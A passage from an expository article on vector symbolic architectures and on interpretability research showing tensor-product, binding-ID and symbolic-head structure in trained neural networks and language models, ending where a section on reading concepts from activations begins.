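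The pattern task is a simple version of Raven's progressive matrices, an intelligence test in which each row of pictures follows a rule and the last picture is missing. *Vector Symbolic Algebras for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (Joffe and Eliasmith, 2025) describes the method used by an earlier solver from Eliasmith's group. The method builds numbers by repeated binding, so that two = one ⊛ one and three = two ⊛ one, where ⊛ is circular convolution, the binding operation in Plate's system. In a row whose pictures contain one, two and three shapes, unbinding each picture from the next gives approximately "one" both times. The solver averages these results into a rule vector. If another row has four shapes, then five, binding "five" with the rule gives "six".

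Spaun's designers calculated most of its connections in advance, and connections changed during a run only in its reward-learning task. Spaun is historically important because it showed that simulated neurons could carry out this algebra all the way from processing an image to producing a movement, but it was limited to eight tasks and could not learn another by itself.

### A system for Raven's matrices

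In 2023, Michael Hersche and colleagues published a more capable solver, a neuro-vector-symbolic architecture. A convolutional network turns each picture into a hypervector that combines the attributes of its objects, such as shape, size and colour. The system compares this vector with a codebook to get a probability for each value of each attribute. A second part of the system tests a small set of rules, such as a value staying constant or increasing steadily, on the first two rows. It applies the most probable rules to the third row and picks the answer closest to the prediction.

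The system scored 87.7% on RAVEN, a large set of computer-generated problems, and 88.1% on I-RAVEN, which removes a shortcut in the answer choices. Calculating with hypervectors made the rule search about a hundred times faster than in a comparable symbolic system. The network learned to read the pictures, but the researchers supplied the attributes, the codebook and the kinds of rule. These scores therefore measure how well the system applies known rules to pictures, which is easier than discovering what kinds of rule exist. Later systems from the same group learn the rules from examples, but the designers still set the form those rules can take.

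In a 2025 study, Giacomo Camposampiero, Hersche and colleagues compared one of those later systems with language models on I-RAVEN problems, which the language models received as text. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 86.6% and the hypervector system 98.6%. With larger matrices, wider ranges of values and uncertain attributes, o3-mini's score fell to 17.0% and the hypervector system's to 88.0%. This is the best evidence for hypervectors as a tool for reasoning, although the test suits a system designed for this kind of matrix, and o3-mini is far behind the language models of 2026.

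### The solver for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus

It is much harder to build the rules into a solver for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC-AGI), because every task has a different rule. Each task has usually about three example pairs of coloured grids, an input and its output, and the solver must produce the output for a new input. Joffe and Eliasmith believe their solver is the first to use hypervectors on ARC-AGI.

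Their solver describes each object by its colour, centre and shape. It encodes positions with fractional binding, which extends repeated binding to fractional numbers of repetitions. For example, the point (3, 2) is encoded as X³ ⊛ Y², and binding that vector with X moves the point one step along the first axis. The vector for a shape is the sum of the vectors for its pixels' positions relative to its centre, so similar shapes have similar vectors.

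The solver starts with six possible definitions of an object, such as a connected group of pixels of one colour, and uses similarity to choose which to try first. It matches each output object to the most similar input object and looks for the smallest set of actions that explains all the pairs. The eleven possible actions include recolour, move, fill and generate. Small one-layer networks then learn when each action applies. In a task where the shortest stripe turns red and the tallest turns blue, they learn a typical shape for each colour. The solver needs no training before it is given a task.

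| Test | Tasks where it reproduced every example | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, public training tasks | 48.8% | 10.8% |
| ARC-AGI-1, public evaluation tasks | 33.5% | 3.0% |
| ARC-AGI-2, public evaluation tasks | 11.7% | 0.0% |
| Sort-of-ARC (move objects of one colour or shape) | 99.4% | 94.5% |
| 1D-ARC (grids with a single row) | 92.9% | 83.1% |

The solver found a program that fitted every example for almost half of the ARC-AGI-1 training tasks, but only about a fifth of those programs gave the right answer for a new grid. Fitting the examples is easier than it sounds, because the "generate" action can draw any object.

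Two kinds of failure result from the solver's design. On 1D-ARC, it solved only 12% of the tasks that flip a pattern, because it has no action for reflection. On Sort-of-ARC, it solved every task that depended on colour but only 89% of those that depended on shape. Colours have unrelated vectors, whereas a U and an O overlap, so the solver sometimes moved both when it should have moved only the O.

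Joffe and Eliasmith emphasise that the solver beats GPT-4 on 1D-ARC with a tiny fraction of the computation. But GPT-4 was already old by then. An early version of OpenAI's o3 had scored 75.7% on a semi-private set of ARC-AGI-1 tasks in December 2024, and GPT-5.2 Pro passed 90% a year later. The solver needs far less computation than these newer models but is much less accurate. The paper also doesn't report results for a version of the solver that uses ordinary lists of object properties instead of hypervectors, so it's unclear how much the hypervectors contributed and how much the hand-written actions did.

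### Hypervector operations inside deep networks

Another approach keeps the deep network and borrows only the algebra. In 2023, Nicolas Menet, Hersche and colleagues introduced MIMONets, which process several inputs in one pass. They bind each input to its own key, add the results, run the sum through most of the network, and unbind each answer at the end. A linear network's output for the sum would be the sum of its outputs for each input, but real networks aren't linear, so they must be trained to keep the inputs apart. The convolutional version ran about two to four times faster than the ordinary network, with accuracy between 0.68 points higher and 3.18 points lower.

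Mohammad Mahmudul Alam and colleagues replaced attention with binding in their Hrrformer, also from 2023. Ordinary attention compares every token's query with every other token's key, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. The Hrrformer binds each key to its value, adds all the pairs into one vector and unbinds that vector with the queries, so the computation grows only in proportion to length. On a set of tests with long inputs, it came close to the best accuracy of the time and trained up to 280 times faster. However, as is usual with a fixed-length sum, a longer text adds more noise to every lookup.

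Both methods gained speed, but neither showed that hypervector operations help a deep network handle new combinations better, and neither has replaced ordinary attention in large language models.

### Where hypervectors compete

Hypervector classifiers are a reasonable choice for a small device that has to learn from a few examples or a steady stream of them, provided that a good way to measure similarity is already known. Examples include recognising languages, sensor signals and short strings. The hardware results above don't include a fair test, which would compare the energy used per correct answer with that of a small neural network tuned with equal care for the same chip.

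The approach hasn't been shown to scale to photographs or open-ended reasoning. The more impressive systems depend on a trained network to turn pictures into vectors, on people to supply the possible rules, or on both. With these in place, the algebra applies rules quickly and reliably. But no system described here learned its own objects, roles and operations from raw data on a large scale, which ordinary deep networks do well.

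## Symbolic structure found inside trained networks

Engineers who work with hypervectors choose the roles and the binding operation. Ordinary networks have neither built in, but they might learn something similar during training. In August 2026, McCoy and colleagues reported evidence that they do, both in small networks and in large language models. Paul Smolensky, one of the four authors, had raised this possibility in his 1990 paper on tensor products.

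### Fitting a tensor product to a network

Their method, DISCOVER, tests whether a simple equation can reproduce a network's vectors closely enough for the network to keep working. The list-reversing network described earlier is the easiest example. Its first half, the encoder, turns a list such as Q M Z into a vector of 64 numbers. The second half, the decoder, writes Z M Q from that vector alone, so the vector must hold every letter and its position.

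DISCOVER has three steps:

1. The researchers choose fillers and roles. Here the fillers are letters and the roles are positions in the list.
2. They fit a vector to each filler and each role, along with a matrix W and a vector b, so that W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + … + fₖ ⊗ rₖ) + b comes as close as possible to the encoder's vector for each training list.
3. They give the decoder the equation's result in place of the encoder's vector, and count how often it still writes the whole list correctly.

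The sum in brackets is a tensor product representation. The filler and role vectors have 20 entries each, so the grid has 400 numbers, which W compresses to 64. W also allows for the kind of scrambling that made the letter pair CA unreadable. The decoder first receives the equation's vectors during the test, so it can't have adapted to them.

*RNNs Implicitly Implement Tensor Product Representations* (2018) used an earlier version of the method and found tensor product structure in small recurrent networks. Standard sentence encoders of the time did not seem to learn robust representations of structure.

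### Why the choice of roles matters

A letter's position can be described in several ways, and McCoy and colleagues tried five.

| Role scheme | Role of M in Q M Z C | Possible roles |
|---|---|---|
| From the left | Second | 6 |
| From the right | Third from last | 6 |
| Both directions | Second and third from last | 21 |
| Neighbours | Between Q and Z | 729 |
| No positions | Present | 1 |

With roles in both directions, the decoder correctly reversed at least 99.98% of test lists in each of the ten networks. Roles from the right did nearly as well, but roles from the left did poorly, even though they describe every list completely.

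The reason is that each scheme commits the equation to a particular kind of regularity. If [Q M Z] stands for the vector of that list, roles from the left require that

[Q M Z] − [Q S] + [V S] = [V M Z]

because the left side takes Q out of first place and puts V there. Now suppose the network counts from the right. Q is third from last in Q M Z but second from last in Q S, so the subtraction removes the wrong thing and the two sides differ. Counting from the right suits reversal, since the last letter always comes out first, however long the list is.

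The bidirectional scheme, with 21 roles, did better than the neighbour scheme, which has 729, so having more roles, and therefore more parameters to fit, does not guarantee a better result. The bidirectional scheme does have more roles than the left-to-right and right-to-left schemes, which have six each.

### Four kinds of small network

McCoy and colleagues repeated the experiment with four architectures and three tasks: copying a list, reversing it, and interleaving letters from its two ends, which turns Q M Z V R into Q R M V Z. They trained ten networks for each combination. With roles in both directions, average accuracy was above 99% for eleven of the twelve combinations and 97.3% for the other.

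One of the architectures was a standard transformer, which is an easy case because it has a separate vector for each letter. The researchers therefore also built a "bottleneck" transformer, whose decoder can see only the vector at the first position. That vector has to hold the whole list, and the equation still fitted it well. (The 97.3% came from bottleneck transformers that reversed lists.)

The structure also depended on the task. Roles that counted positions from the left mostly suited networks trained to copy, and roles that counted from the right mostly suited networks trained to reverse. The equation could fit networks reasonably well without positions only if they sorted letters alphabetically, a task in which the original order makes no difference.

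### The period at the end of a sentence

A language model has no single vector for a sentence, so McCoy and colleagues used the vector of the period at the end, the first token whose vector can draw on the whole sentence. They took these vectors from five depths in each of seven models, including GPT-2 XL, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 27B. The texts were lists of three to five nouns, short sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", and longer sentences with varied grammar.

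They first trained separate decoders to write out the text from the period's vector. The decoders were perfect on the short sentences, typically above 85% on lists, and typically above 50% on the longer sentences, where a single wrong word counts as failure. The researchers then replaced the period's vector with the equation's version. The decoders stayed perfect on the short sentences and did about as well as before on lists.

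For the longer sentences, word positions counted from both ends fit much better than grammatical roles, even when the decoder had to produce a grammatical analysis instead of the sentence. The period's representation therefore seems to encode mainly word order.

These decoders were not part of the language models, so the experiment shows that the structure is in the vectors, but not that a language model uses it.

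### Six tasks in GPT-OSS-20b

To find out whether a language model uses such structure, the researchers tested GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. It had to do arithmetic, choose the conclusion of a syllogism, predict the output of short Python programs, and rewrite sentences in the passive, in the present tense or as questions. The researchers kept the vectors for the fixed instructions but replaced those for every input token after them, in all 25 layers, so the model had to generate its answer from the replacements.

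The best scheme assumed that each token's vector contains that token and every earlier one, with roles suited to the task. In "The spy helped the poet", for example, the vector for "poet" would contain "spy" in a role that combines the two words' positions, "subject noun" and "object noun". With vectors built this way, GPT-OSS did almost as well as with its own. The largest average loss was 2.36 percentage points, in arithmetic. Schemes in which each vector held only its own token did worse on every task, so the vectors combine several role-filler pairs.

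### Editing one part

McCoy and colleagues also edited single role-filler pairs, as described for "cats chase dogs". They subtracted the fitted vector for one pair from the network's own vector and added the fitted vector for another. This worked almost every time in the small networks that encode a list as one vector.

In GPT-OSS, the average success rate across 31 types of edit, each tested on 100 examples, was 90.3%. Some edits replaced a filler, such as changing the 3 in −2 + 3 × −4 to an 8, which should change the answer from −14 to −34. Edits of this type worked 97.8% of the time.

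Others moved a filler to a new role. For the sentence "The economists stopped the polite tourists", the researchers subtracted the vector for "polite" as an adjective on the object and added the vector for "polite" as an adjective on the subject. If the edit worked, GPT-OSS would treat the sentence as "The polite economists stopped the tourists". When the task was to put sentences into the present tense, moving an adjective this way succeeded 98% of the time.

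Because later tokens also carry traces of "polite", a full edit changes their vectors too. When the researchers edited only the token itself, replacing a filler still worked almost as well, but moving one worked much less often. A word's identity seems to be stored mostly at its own token, while its place in the structure is spread over many tokens.

An edit that moves "polite" might only be changing its place in the word order. To check, the researchers compared pairs of edits like these:

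- "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian" → "The dancer behind the tutor recognizes the popular librarian"
- "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian" → "The dancer recognizes the tutor behind the popular librarian"

Both edits move "popular" from fifth place to eighth, but they make different grammatical changes. If only word order mattered, either edit would work on either sentence, but each worked only on its own. The separation was less clear for sentences with relative clauses, where the wrong edit worked up to 61% of the time. GPT-OSS's code therefore reflects grammar, but word order still plays some part.

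### Role-filler pairs that the equation had never seen

A good fit alone doesn't prove that a network binds fillers to roles systematically. The network might have learned an unrelated vector for each pair, such as "C in third place", and an equation with enough free parameters could reproduce them all. McCoy and colleagues confirmed this when DISCOVER closely fitted a network they had deliberately built from unrelated random vectors.

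They therefore withheld some pairs while fitting the equation. The fitting data might include C in other places and other letters in third place, but never C in third place. The equation can compute the missing vector from the vectors for C and for third place if the network binds systematically, but not if each pair has a vector of its own. On the network built from random vectors, the equation failed completely on lists containing withheld pairs.

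Guessing would get some lists right. Suppose the test list is A M C D Q W, and the pairings of A with first place, C with third and D with fourth were withheld from the equation. The equation can still place M, Q and W, and the other three letters can be arranged in 3! = 6 ways, so a guess is right one time in six. In general, the chance of guessing n withheld pairs correctly is 1/n!.

Nearly all the networks beat this baseline when several pairs were new. The exceptions were the transformer that interleaved letters, the first layer of some language models, and GPT-OSS on arithmetic. In the arithmetic trials used to tune the method, the equation scored only 43% with two withheld pairs, below the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers don't explain this failure. It may have happened because there are only ten digits, and withholding three from each position left just seven for estimating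 that position's effect. GPT-OSS may also not bind digits to positions systematically.

Success elsewhere often depended on a penalty that pushed the equation to use fewer dimensions for its fillers and roles. In tuning trials on three language models, with five withheld pairs per example, the penalty raised accuracy from 0% to between 86% and 90%. The penalty can't create regularity that a network lacks. Without it, though, the equation had enough room to memorise the pairs, so a good fit to familiar pairs can be weak evidence of regularity.

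### Roles, templates and rival codes

The researchers supplied the roles in every experiment. If none of their schemes had fitted, the network might still have had a structure that nobody thought of. A scheme can also fit when it contains more detail than the network does. For example, roles that count positions from both ends would fit a network that counts only from the left, because the equation can leave the second half of each role unused. DISCOVER therefore provides stronger evidence that some role-filler structure is present than it does for any particular one.

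The texts also came from templates, and GPT-OSS was the only language model whose own answers the researchers tested. They point out that everyday language mixes rules with looser statistical patterns, so it may be harder to fit. In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) provide some independent evidence. They balanced active, passive and other sentence constructions so that word order gave no clue to who did what to whom. In three language models, simple linear probes could still classify a noun as the doer or receiver of the action from a vector, with almost perfect accuracy. This shows that the vectors contain the information, but not that it has the form of a tensor product.

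DISCOVER also can't identify which vector-symbolic architecture a network resembles. Multiply-add-permute and Plate's system compress the tensor product's grid in different ways, but the matrix W can perform either compression, so the equation would fit both. A good fit doesn't show how a network computes its vectors either. Transformers usually have no component that multiplies a filler by a role, so they must produce the same structure by other means.

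### Does the evidence support limitivism?

In one experiment, the decoder for GPT-OSS's middle layer reconstructed 96% of the longer sentences from the equation's versions of the period vectors and 71% from the actual vectors, even though it had trained only on the actual ones.

This is possible because the equation uses one vector for each role-filler pair. Suppose "clever" in a certain position adds [2, 1] to the period's vector on average, but [1.2, 1.4] in one particular sentence. The equation adds [2, 1] every time. If the decoder has learned to recognize vectors near [2, 1], it can decode the equation's version more easily.

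McCoy and colleagues conclude that the symbolic structure is real, because a decoder trained on the actual vectors came to rely on it, but that the network realises it only approximately. They also cite the edits, which succeeded often but not always. They take this to rule out both the eliminative position, that symbols are a loose description, and the implementational position, that the network carries out an exact symbol system, leaving limitivism, which Smolensky proposed in 1988.

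The equation takes the sentence's words and their positions as input, so it can restore a word that the period's vector has lost entirely. Some of the gain from 71% to 96% may therefore come from this added information and not from a cleaner version of what the vector already held. GPT-OSS also has little need for a complete record at the period, because it can attend to the earlier words directly.

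The model's own tasks are a better test. GPT-OSS chose the right conclusion for only 76% of syllogisms. If inexact codes caused its mistakes, replacing them with the equation's idealised vectors should have made it more accurate, but its accuracy hardly changed. Most of the mistakes probably have another cause, such as the way the model uses the codes.

A poor match between vectors doesn't prove that the symbols are inexact either. Zhang and McCoy fitted the same kind of equation to period vectors in three language models and explained 64–74% of the variance. The rest could be noise or accurate information about something else, such as which word is likely to come next. In one of their recurrent networks, the equation explained 83% of the variance, yet the decoder reversed every test list correctly. Voltages in a digital computer also vary without affecting its results. A defender of the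 implementational position could argue that the variation is just as harmless in a neural network whose later layers restore exact values, as clean-up memory does for hypervectors.

The failed edits are ambiguous for a similar reason. McCoy and colleagues take them to show that GPT-OSS doesn't process its internal symbols exactly as a symbol system would, but an edit would also fail if the fitted vectors or the researchers' chosen roles were slightly wrong.

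Errors that followed the intrusion formula, or deviations that shrank steadily towards a limit, would be harder to explain away. McCoy and colleagues don't specify what has to increase for a network to approach that limit, though perhaps it is training, network size or numerical precision. Their experiments don't track the deviations as any of these grows.

The case against the eliminative position is stronger. *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence* argues that networks can internalise symbol systems through practice, but only as fallible approximations. Both sides can therefore accept that the structure is approximate, but they disagree about whether it explains anything. An equation that correctly predicts the effects of 31 types of edit is more than a loose description. An eliminativist can fairly reply that all these tasks have exact rules, so a symbolic description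 was bound to do well on them.

### Compositional codes without compositional generalisation

These results seem to conflict with the experiments in which networks failed on new combinations, such as "hedgehog" as an object in COGS. A network that binds fillers to roles systematically should handle such combinations.

The test with withheld pairs is consistent with those failures, because McCoy and colleagues withheld pairs only from the equation, not from the networks' training. The test shows that the pairs a network has learned fit a common pattern, but not that the network would extend the pattern to a pair it has never met.

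To explain how the two can come apart, McCoy and colleagues use word2vec, an early system that stores one vector for each word. Its vectors became known for regularities such as

king − man + woman ≈ queen

Later work questioned how reliable word2vec analogies such as "king − man + woman ≈ queen" are. When they hold, it is because the words occur in related contexts, not because word2vec's design builds them in. Training moves each vector separately, so if "queen" were missing from the training text, its vector would stay where it started. Equations involving "queen" would fail, but the other vectors would be as regular as before.

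The "jump" test in SCAN looks like a case of this, since the network's vector for "jump" ended up unlike those for the other verbs.

Transformers are much more complex than a table of vectors, so McCoy and colleagues offer this only as a possibility. DISCOVER could help test it. Researchers could train a network without "hedgehog" as an object, fit the equation to the pairs it was trained on, and use the equation to compute the missing vector. If the network succeeds with the computed vector but fails with its own, its encoding of the new pair is at fault. If it fails with both, the problem may lie in the later layers that use the encoding.

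## How language models tie attributes to entities

To answer "Ann drinks tea. Bob drinks coffee. What does Bob drink?", a language model has to bind each drink to the right person. DISCOVER showed that role-filler pairs can describe a model's vectors, but it didn't show how the model forms the pairs or retrieves the right one later. Short texts like this one are useful for studying both steps because the pairing is new, so the model can't have memorised the answer in training.

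A transformer can't write "coffee" into the vector for the first "Bob", because "coffee" comes later in the text. *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (2026) points out that the vector for "Bob" can still serve as an address, and the vector for a later token can link that address to a value such as "coffee".

### Binding IDs

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave an early account of such addresses. They told the model LLaMA 30B that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then asked for each person's city. On their account, the model adds a label, or binding ID, to each person's vector and a matching one to the country's:

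vector at "Bob" = Bob + second person ID

vector at "Thailand" = Thailand + second country ID

To answer a question about Bob, the model looks for the country whose ID matches Bob's.

To test this, they estimated the difference between the first and second country IDs by averaging over 500 texts. They then added the difference to the first country's vector and subtracted it from the second's, exchanging the IDs without changing the countries. Accuracy fell from 99–100% to 0–3%. Guessing would have given about 50%, so the model was consistently choosing the other person's city. Exchanging the people's IDs had the same effect, and exchanging both restored accuracy to at least 97%. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

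The IDs also worked across tasks. With three pairs per text, IDs from a task about coloured shapes gave 71% accuracy on the capitals task, compared with 88% for IDs from the capitals task itself and 31% for random vectors. Feng and Steinhardt found binding IDs in every sufficiently large model they tested from two model families, but one question-answering task relied on a different mechanism.

In this scheme the model adds a label to a word's vector, whereas a vector-symbolic architecture would multiply the two. Addition works because each word keeps its own vector, so each label stays matched to its word.

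### Retrieval by position, word and pointer

Two or three pairs are an easy case. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) used lists of up to 20 groups and found that models retrieve an answer in three ways. A shorter list shows how they told these three ways apart. The model reads that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and has to say what Tim loves. In a second text, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and it has to say what Ann loves.

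The researchers took the vector at the last token of the second text, just before the model retrieves its answer, and put it into the first run. The new answer depends on what that vector specifies.

| Mechanism | What the vector specifies | Answer in the first text |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second pair | Jam |
| Lexical | The pair that contains Ann | Ale |
| Reflexive | A pointer to the word "pie" | Pie |

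The positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms all contributed. In Gemma 2 2B, with 20 groups, position almost completely determined the answer for the first and last groups but accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle. Many of the other answers there came from groups close to the right position. The more precise lexical and reflexive mechanisms compensated for this imprecision.

The pointer is useful for questions such as "Who loves tea?" Tim's name comes before "tea", so its vector can't record what he loves, and the model has to find a pointer to "Tim" first. To check that the pointer wasn't just the answer, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used a second text whose answer, "cod", didn't occur in the first. When they transferred the vector from the second text to the first, the model didn't answer "cod", but it did when they used a vector from one layer later. The earlier vector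 therefore held a reference that works only if the word is in the text.

A formula that combined the three mechanisms matched Gemma's answer probabilities with an average similarity of 0.95, on a scale from 0 to 1. A formula that used only position scored 0.44, slightly worse than treating all groups as equally likely. The same mixture appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

These results qualify the binding-ID account but don't necessarily contradict it. Feng and Steinhardt found that moving the entities' vectors to different token positions hardly changed the answers, so a binding ID doesn't record exact location, but it could still record order, such as "second pair". They also found that the model confuses IDs whose vectors are close together. If the IDs for "ninth" and "tenth" have similar vectors, wrong answers should come from neighbouring pairs, as they did in the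 long lists.

### A grid of entities and relations

People in a story usually have more than one attribute, so a label for the person isn't enough to identify a particular attribute. In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) studied texts in which, for example, Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose comes from Austin and lives in Berlin. Here, Berlin belongs to the second person, Jose, and the second relation, where someone lives.

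In the middle layers of Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-8B, researchers found a small set of directions from which they could read the numbers of the person and relation that an attribute belonged to. When they plotted the attributes along the two main directions, the points formed a rough grid, with people along one axis and relations along the other. They then moved the vector for "Berlin" across this plane and asked the model where Jose lives, giving "Sean to Perm" as an example. The model favoured "Berlin" most strongly when its vector was in the cell for the second person and second relation, and less strongly the further the vector was from that cell. Large disturbances along the grid's directions sharply reduced accuracy, but equally large ones in random directions had little effect.

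Relations with similar meanings, such as hating a job and disliking it, had similar positions on the relation axis, so the axis isn't purely a count. Using random hypervectors for roles would avoid this overlap. The texts were also synthetic, and Dai and colleagues didn't determine how the model builds the grid.

### Two entities at one token

A single token can also hold information about two entities. Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, gave Qwen3-32B descriptions of eight characters, each with one of 15 traits. A probe could recover the current character's trait almost perfectly from the vectors at the ends of sentences, and often the previous character's trait too. The probe read the two traits from largely unrelated directions, which Bogdan and Lindsey call the current-entity and prior-entity slots.

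The model used the slots for different purposes. In one test, the text described Alice as tall and Bob, the next character, as cool. Changing the information about Alice stored at Bob's tokens affected the model's answer to "Who came after Alice?" and, in another experiment, whether it reported a conflict between neighbours. The change had almost no effect on the model's answers about whether anyone was tall and who it was. For those questions, the model used the information at Alice's tokens. A probe's success therefore doesn't show that a model can use the information the probe finds for every purpose.

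Some sentences seem to require two bindings at one word. Bogdan and Lindsey tested models on sentence pairs such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." Here "food" must be bound to both Alice's preparing and Bob's consuming. Qwen3-32B was barely above chance at choosing between food and drinks, and much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3 70B, often failed. Most models were nearly perfect when each fact had its own sentence. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, frontier models at the time, succeeded most consistently on the combined sentences.

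Plain addition fails in this case, because one vector has to hold both facts. A vector-symbolic architecture would add two products instead:

prepares ⊙ Alice + consumes ⊙ Bob

The frontier models may do something similar, use separate slots, or store one of the facts at a neighbouring token, but nobody has examined their internals to find out. The test also required an immediate answer, whereas a model that reasons in writing can first restate the facts as separate sentences.

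### Attention as soft binding

*Attention as Binding* (Dhayalkar, 2026), a conceptual paper without experiments, interprets the whole transformer as an approximate vector-symbolic architecture. In this interpretation, keys act as roles, values as fillers, and a query as the role to look up. Adding each layer's output to the token's vector corresponds to bundling.

The comparison is exact for a simplified form of attention. Suppose two tokens have keys k₁ and k₂ and values v₁ and v₂, and attention weights each value by the dot product of its key with the query q. Then:

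(q · k₁)v₁ + (q · k₂)v₂ = (v₁ ⊗ k₁ + v₂ ⊗ k₂)q

The right-hand side is a tensor product representation multiplied by a role vector, which is how Smolensky's scheme unbinds a filler.

Real transformers first put the dot products through a softmax, which exaggerates their differences and makes the weights add up to 1. If one key out of 100 scores 8 and the others score 1, it gets about 92% of the weight. If the weights were proportional to the scores, it would get about 7%. The softmax thus partly serves as a clean-up memory, though its output is still a blend.

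Unlike a hypervector, which has a fixed size, a standard transformer's memory grows with the text because the model stores a separate key and value for each token. Dhayalkar also notes that keys in real models overlap, one attention head may do several jobs, and attention can spread over many tokens.

The biggest difference is that attention does not bind a key and a value into a new vector. They belong together only because the model computes both from the same token, whose vector must already contain the right label. Attention is therefore much closer to unbinding than to binding.

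*A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (Oh and Demberg, 2026) provides some evidence that keys act as roles. Its test texts put a rabbit in box R, a sock in box S and a toy in box T, then tell the model to swap the contents of R and S. When asked what is in box R, the models mostly keep the original pairs and redirect the lookup from R's binding ID to S's when they answer, rather than relying on a rewritten list. In Gemma 2 9B, 38 of the 672 attention heads were enough for 89% accuracy, compared with 34% for random sets of the same size.

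Oh and Demberg then edited the queries and keys of the attention heads that determine where the model attends. Changing the binding ID in the query moved most of a head's attention to the other pair in 47% of cases, and swapping the IDs in the keys did so in 31%. When they changed the query and the original pair's keys to the same new ID, so that the two matched again, the figure fell to 12%, close to the 6% for a random change, as expected if the heads match roles. In two Llama models, however, the changes didn't cancel out, so the analogy fits some models better than others.

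### Heads that handle abstract patterns

A binding ID ties one word to another, but a rule has to work for any word. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested Llama 3 70B on patterns of random words. For example, after "lamp fox lamp" and "tin oak tin", which follow the pattern ABA, the model should continue "map sun" with "map". If the examples followed the other pattern, ABB, the right answer would be "sun". The model got 95% right.

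They found three groups of attention heads that work in sequence:

1. In early layers, symbol abstraction heads compare the third word of each example with the first two. They record which place the repeated word came from, and mostly leave out the word itself. The result acts as a variable, A or B.
2. In middle layers, symbolic induction heads use the variables from the examples to predict that the next one is A.
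3. In later layers, retrieval heads find the word that A stands for in the unfinished example, "map".

To isolate the variable from the word, the researchers compared prompts such as "lamp fox lamp" and "fox lamp lamp". The third word is "lamp" in both, but it stands for A in the first pattern (ABA) and B in the second (ABB). Copying the outputs of the abstraction heads at that word from one prompt to the other pushed the model towards the other pattern's answer. Switching off the most important heads in any of the three groups quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero. Switching off the least important heads in the same layers had this effect only when almost all of them were off.

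A and B are roles in the tensor-product sense, and the words are their fillers. The separation is incomplete because the outputs of the first two groups retain some information about the particular words. Yang and colleagues therefore describe the model as approximating symbol processing. They suggest that the leftover information could explain why a model's reasoning sometimes depends on subject matter that should be irrelevant.

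### Does varied data or architecture produce these mechanisms?

Nobody designed Llama to have these heads, so either its architecture or its training data must have favoured them. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, tried to separate their effects by training small networks from scratch on the same kind of pattern. Each input had one complete example and two words of another, using arbitrary tokens as words.

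Their main test swaps role vectors. They averaged a network's activations at the third token over 1,000 ABA prompts, and did the same for ABB. On a new ABA prompt, they subtracted the ABA average and added the ABB one at every layer, leaving the input unchanged. If the network represents the rule separately from the words, it should give the ABB answer. The flip rate is the share of prompts on which the answer changes from the ABA one to the ABB one.

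| What varied | Less varied data | Flip rate | More varied data | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 200 | Near 0% | 100,000 | 100% |
| Different tokens | 50 | 0% | 500 | Close to 100% |
| Rules, with 100 tokens | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |
| Tokens limited to one role | All | Near 0% | None | 98% |

The first row is weaker evidence than it looks, because the networks trained on 200 examples memorised them and failed on new prompts, leaving no general solution to examine. The network with 100 tokens and two rules is more informative, since it handled new prompts well but had a flip rate of only 5%. Its solution relied on simple statistics of the tokens.

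The last row shows why that matters. If some tokens always play A in training and the rest always play B, a network can memorize each token's role instead of learning the rule. Networks trained this way were nearly perfect on prompts that kept the same assignments. When Li and Webb reversed the assignments, networks with a vocabulary of 100 tokens failed, but those with much larger vocabularies still succeeded.

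To test the role of the architecture, researchers removed parts of the transformer that might favour symbols. One version had different MLP weights at each position, another used the same vector for query, key and value, and a third replaced the dot product in attention with a small network. The first two had flip rates of 100%, and the third had a rate of about 90%. A plain feed-forward network with no attention also reached 100% in all five runs, but needed about twice as many training steps as the transformer. Transformers and feed-forward networks both reached 100% on a binding task as well, with inputs such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the answer is "tall".

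Li and Webb conclude that symbolic mechanisms arise mainly from diverse data rather than from architecture. Their experiments show that attention isn't necessary on the tasks they tested, and that models trained on more varied data are more likely to learn a rule instead of a shortcut. Uselis and colleagues' results on image networks suggest the same.

The wider claim is less secure. With only 50 or 100 tokens, the flip rate eventually rose sharply if training continued long after the network had learned the task, so limited variety delayed the mechanism but did not prevent it. Network size also mattered. With 50 tokens, the standard 12-layer transformer had a flip rate of 0% when its accuracy levelled off, while a two-layer version had already reached 96%, perhaps because it was too small to learn the statistical shortcut. The comparison of 2 and 10 rules also changed the length of the rules,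 from three tokens to five.

These inputs were so short and regular that a feed-forward network could learn what to do with each position. In ordinary text, the relevant words can be anywhere, so an architecture that can search for them may matter much more. The transformers developed only the first of the three groups of heads found in Llama. Instead of developing the other two, they gradually rotated their vectors so that the right word ended up in the directions that determine the output. A high flip rate with two rules shows only that a network stores one yes-or-no fact independently of the words, which is a small part of what a symbol system does.

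The results on role assignments partly support Fodor and McLaughlin's complaint that connectionist theory allows systematicity but does not require it, because the same architecture learned a general rule from some data and separate habits for particular tokens from other data. But training on varied data may be the kind of mechanism that critics of connectionism asked for, at least where it makes shortcuts harder to learn than the rule.

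## Reading concepts out of a trained network

Each experiment on binding tested for one mechanism. Monitoring a model requires a more general tool that takes the model's activations and returns concepts a person can read. Most such tools rely on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a network represents features as directions in its activation space.

### The linear representation hypothesis

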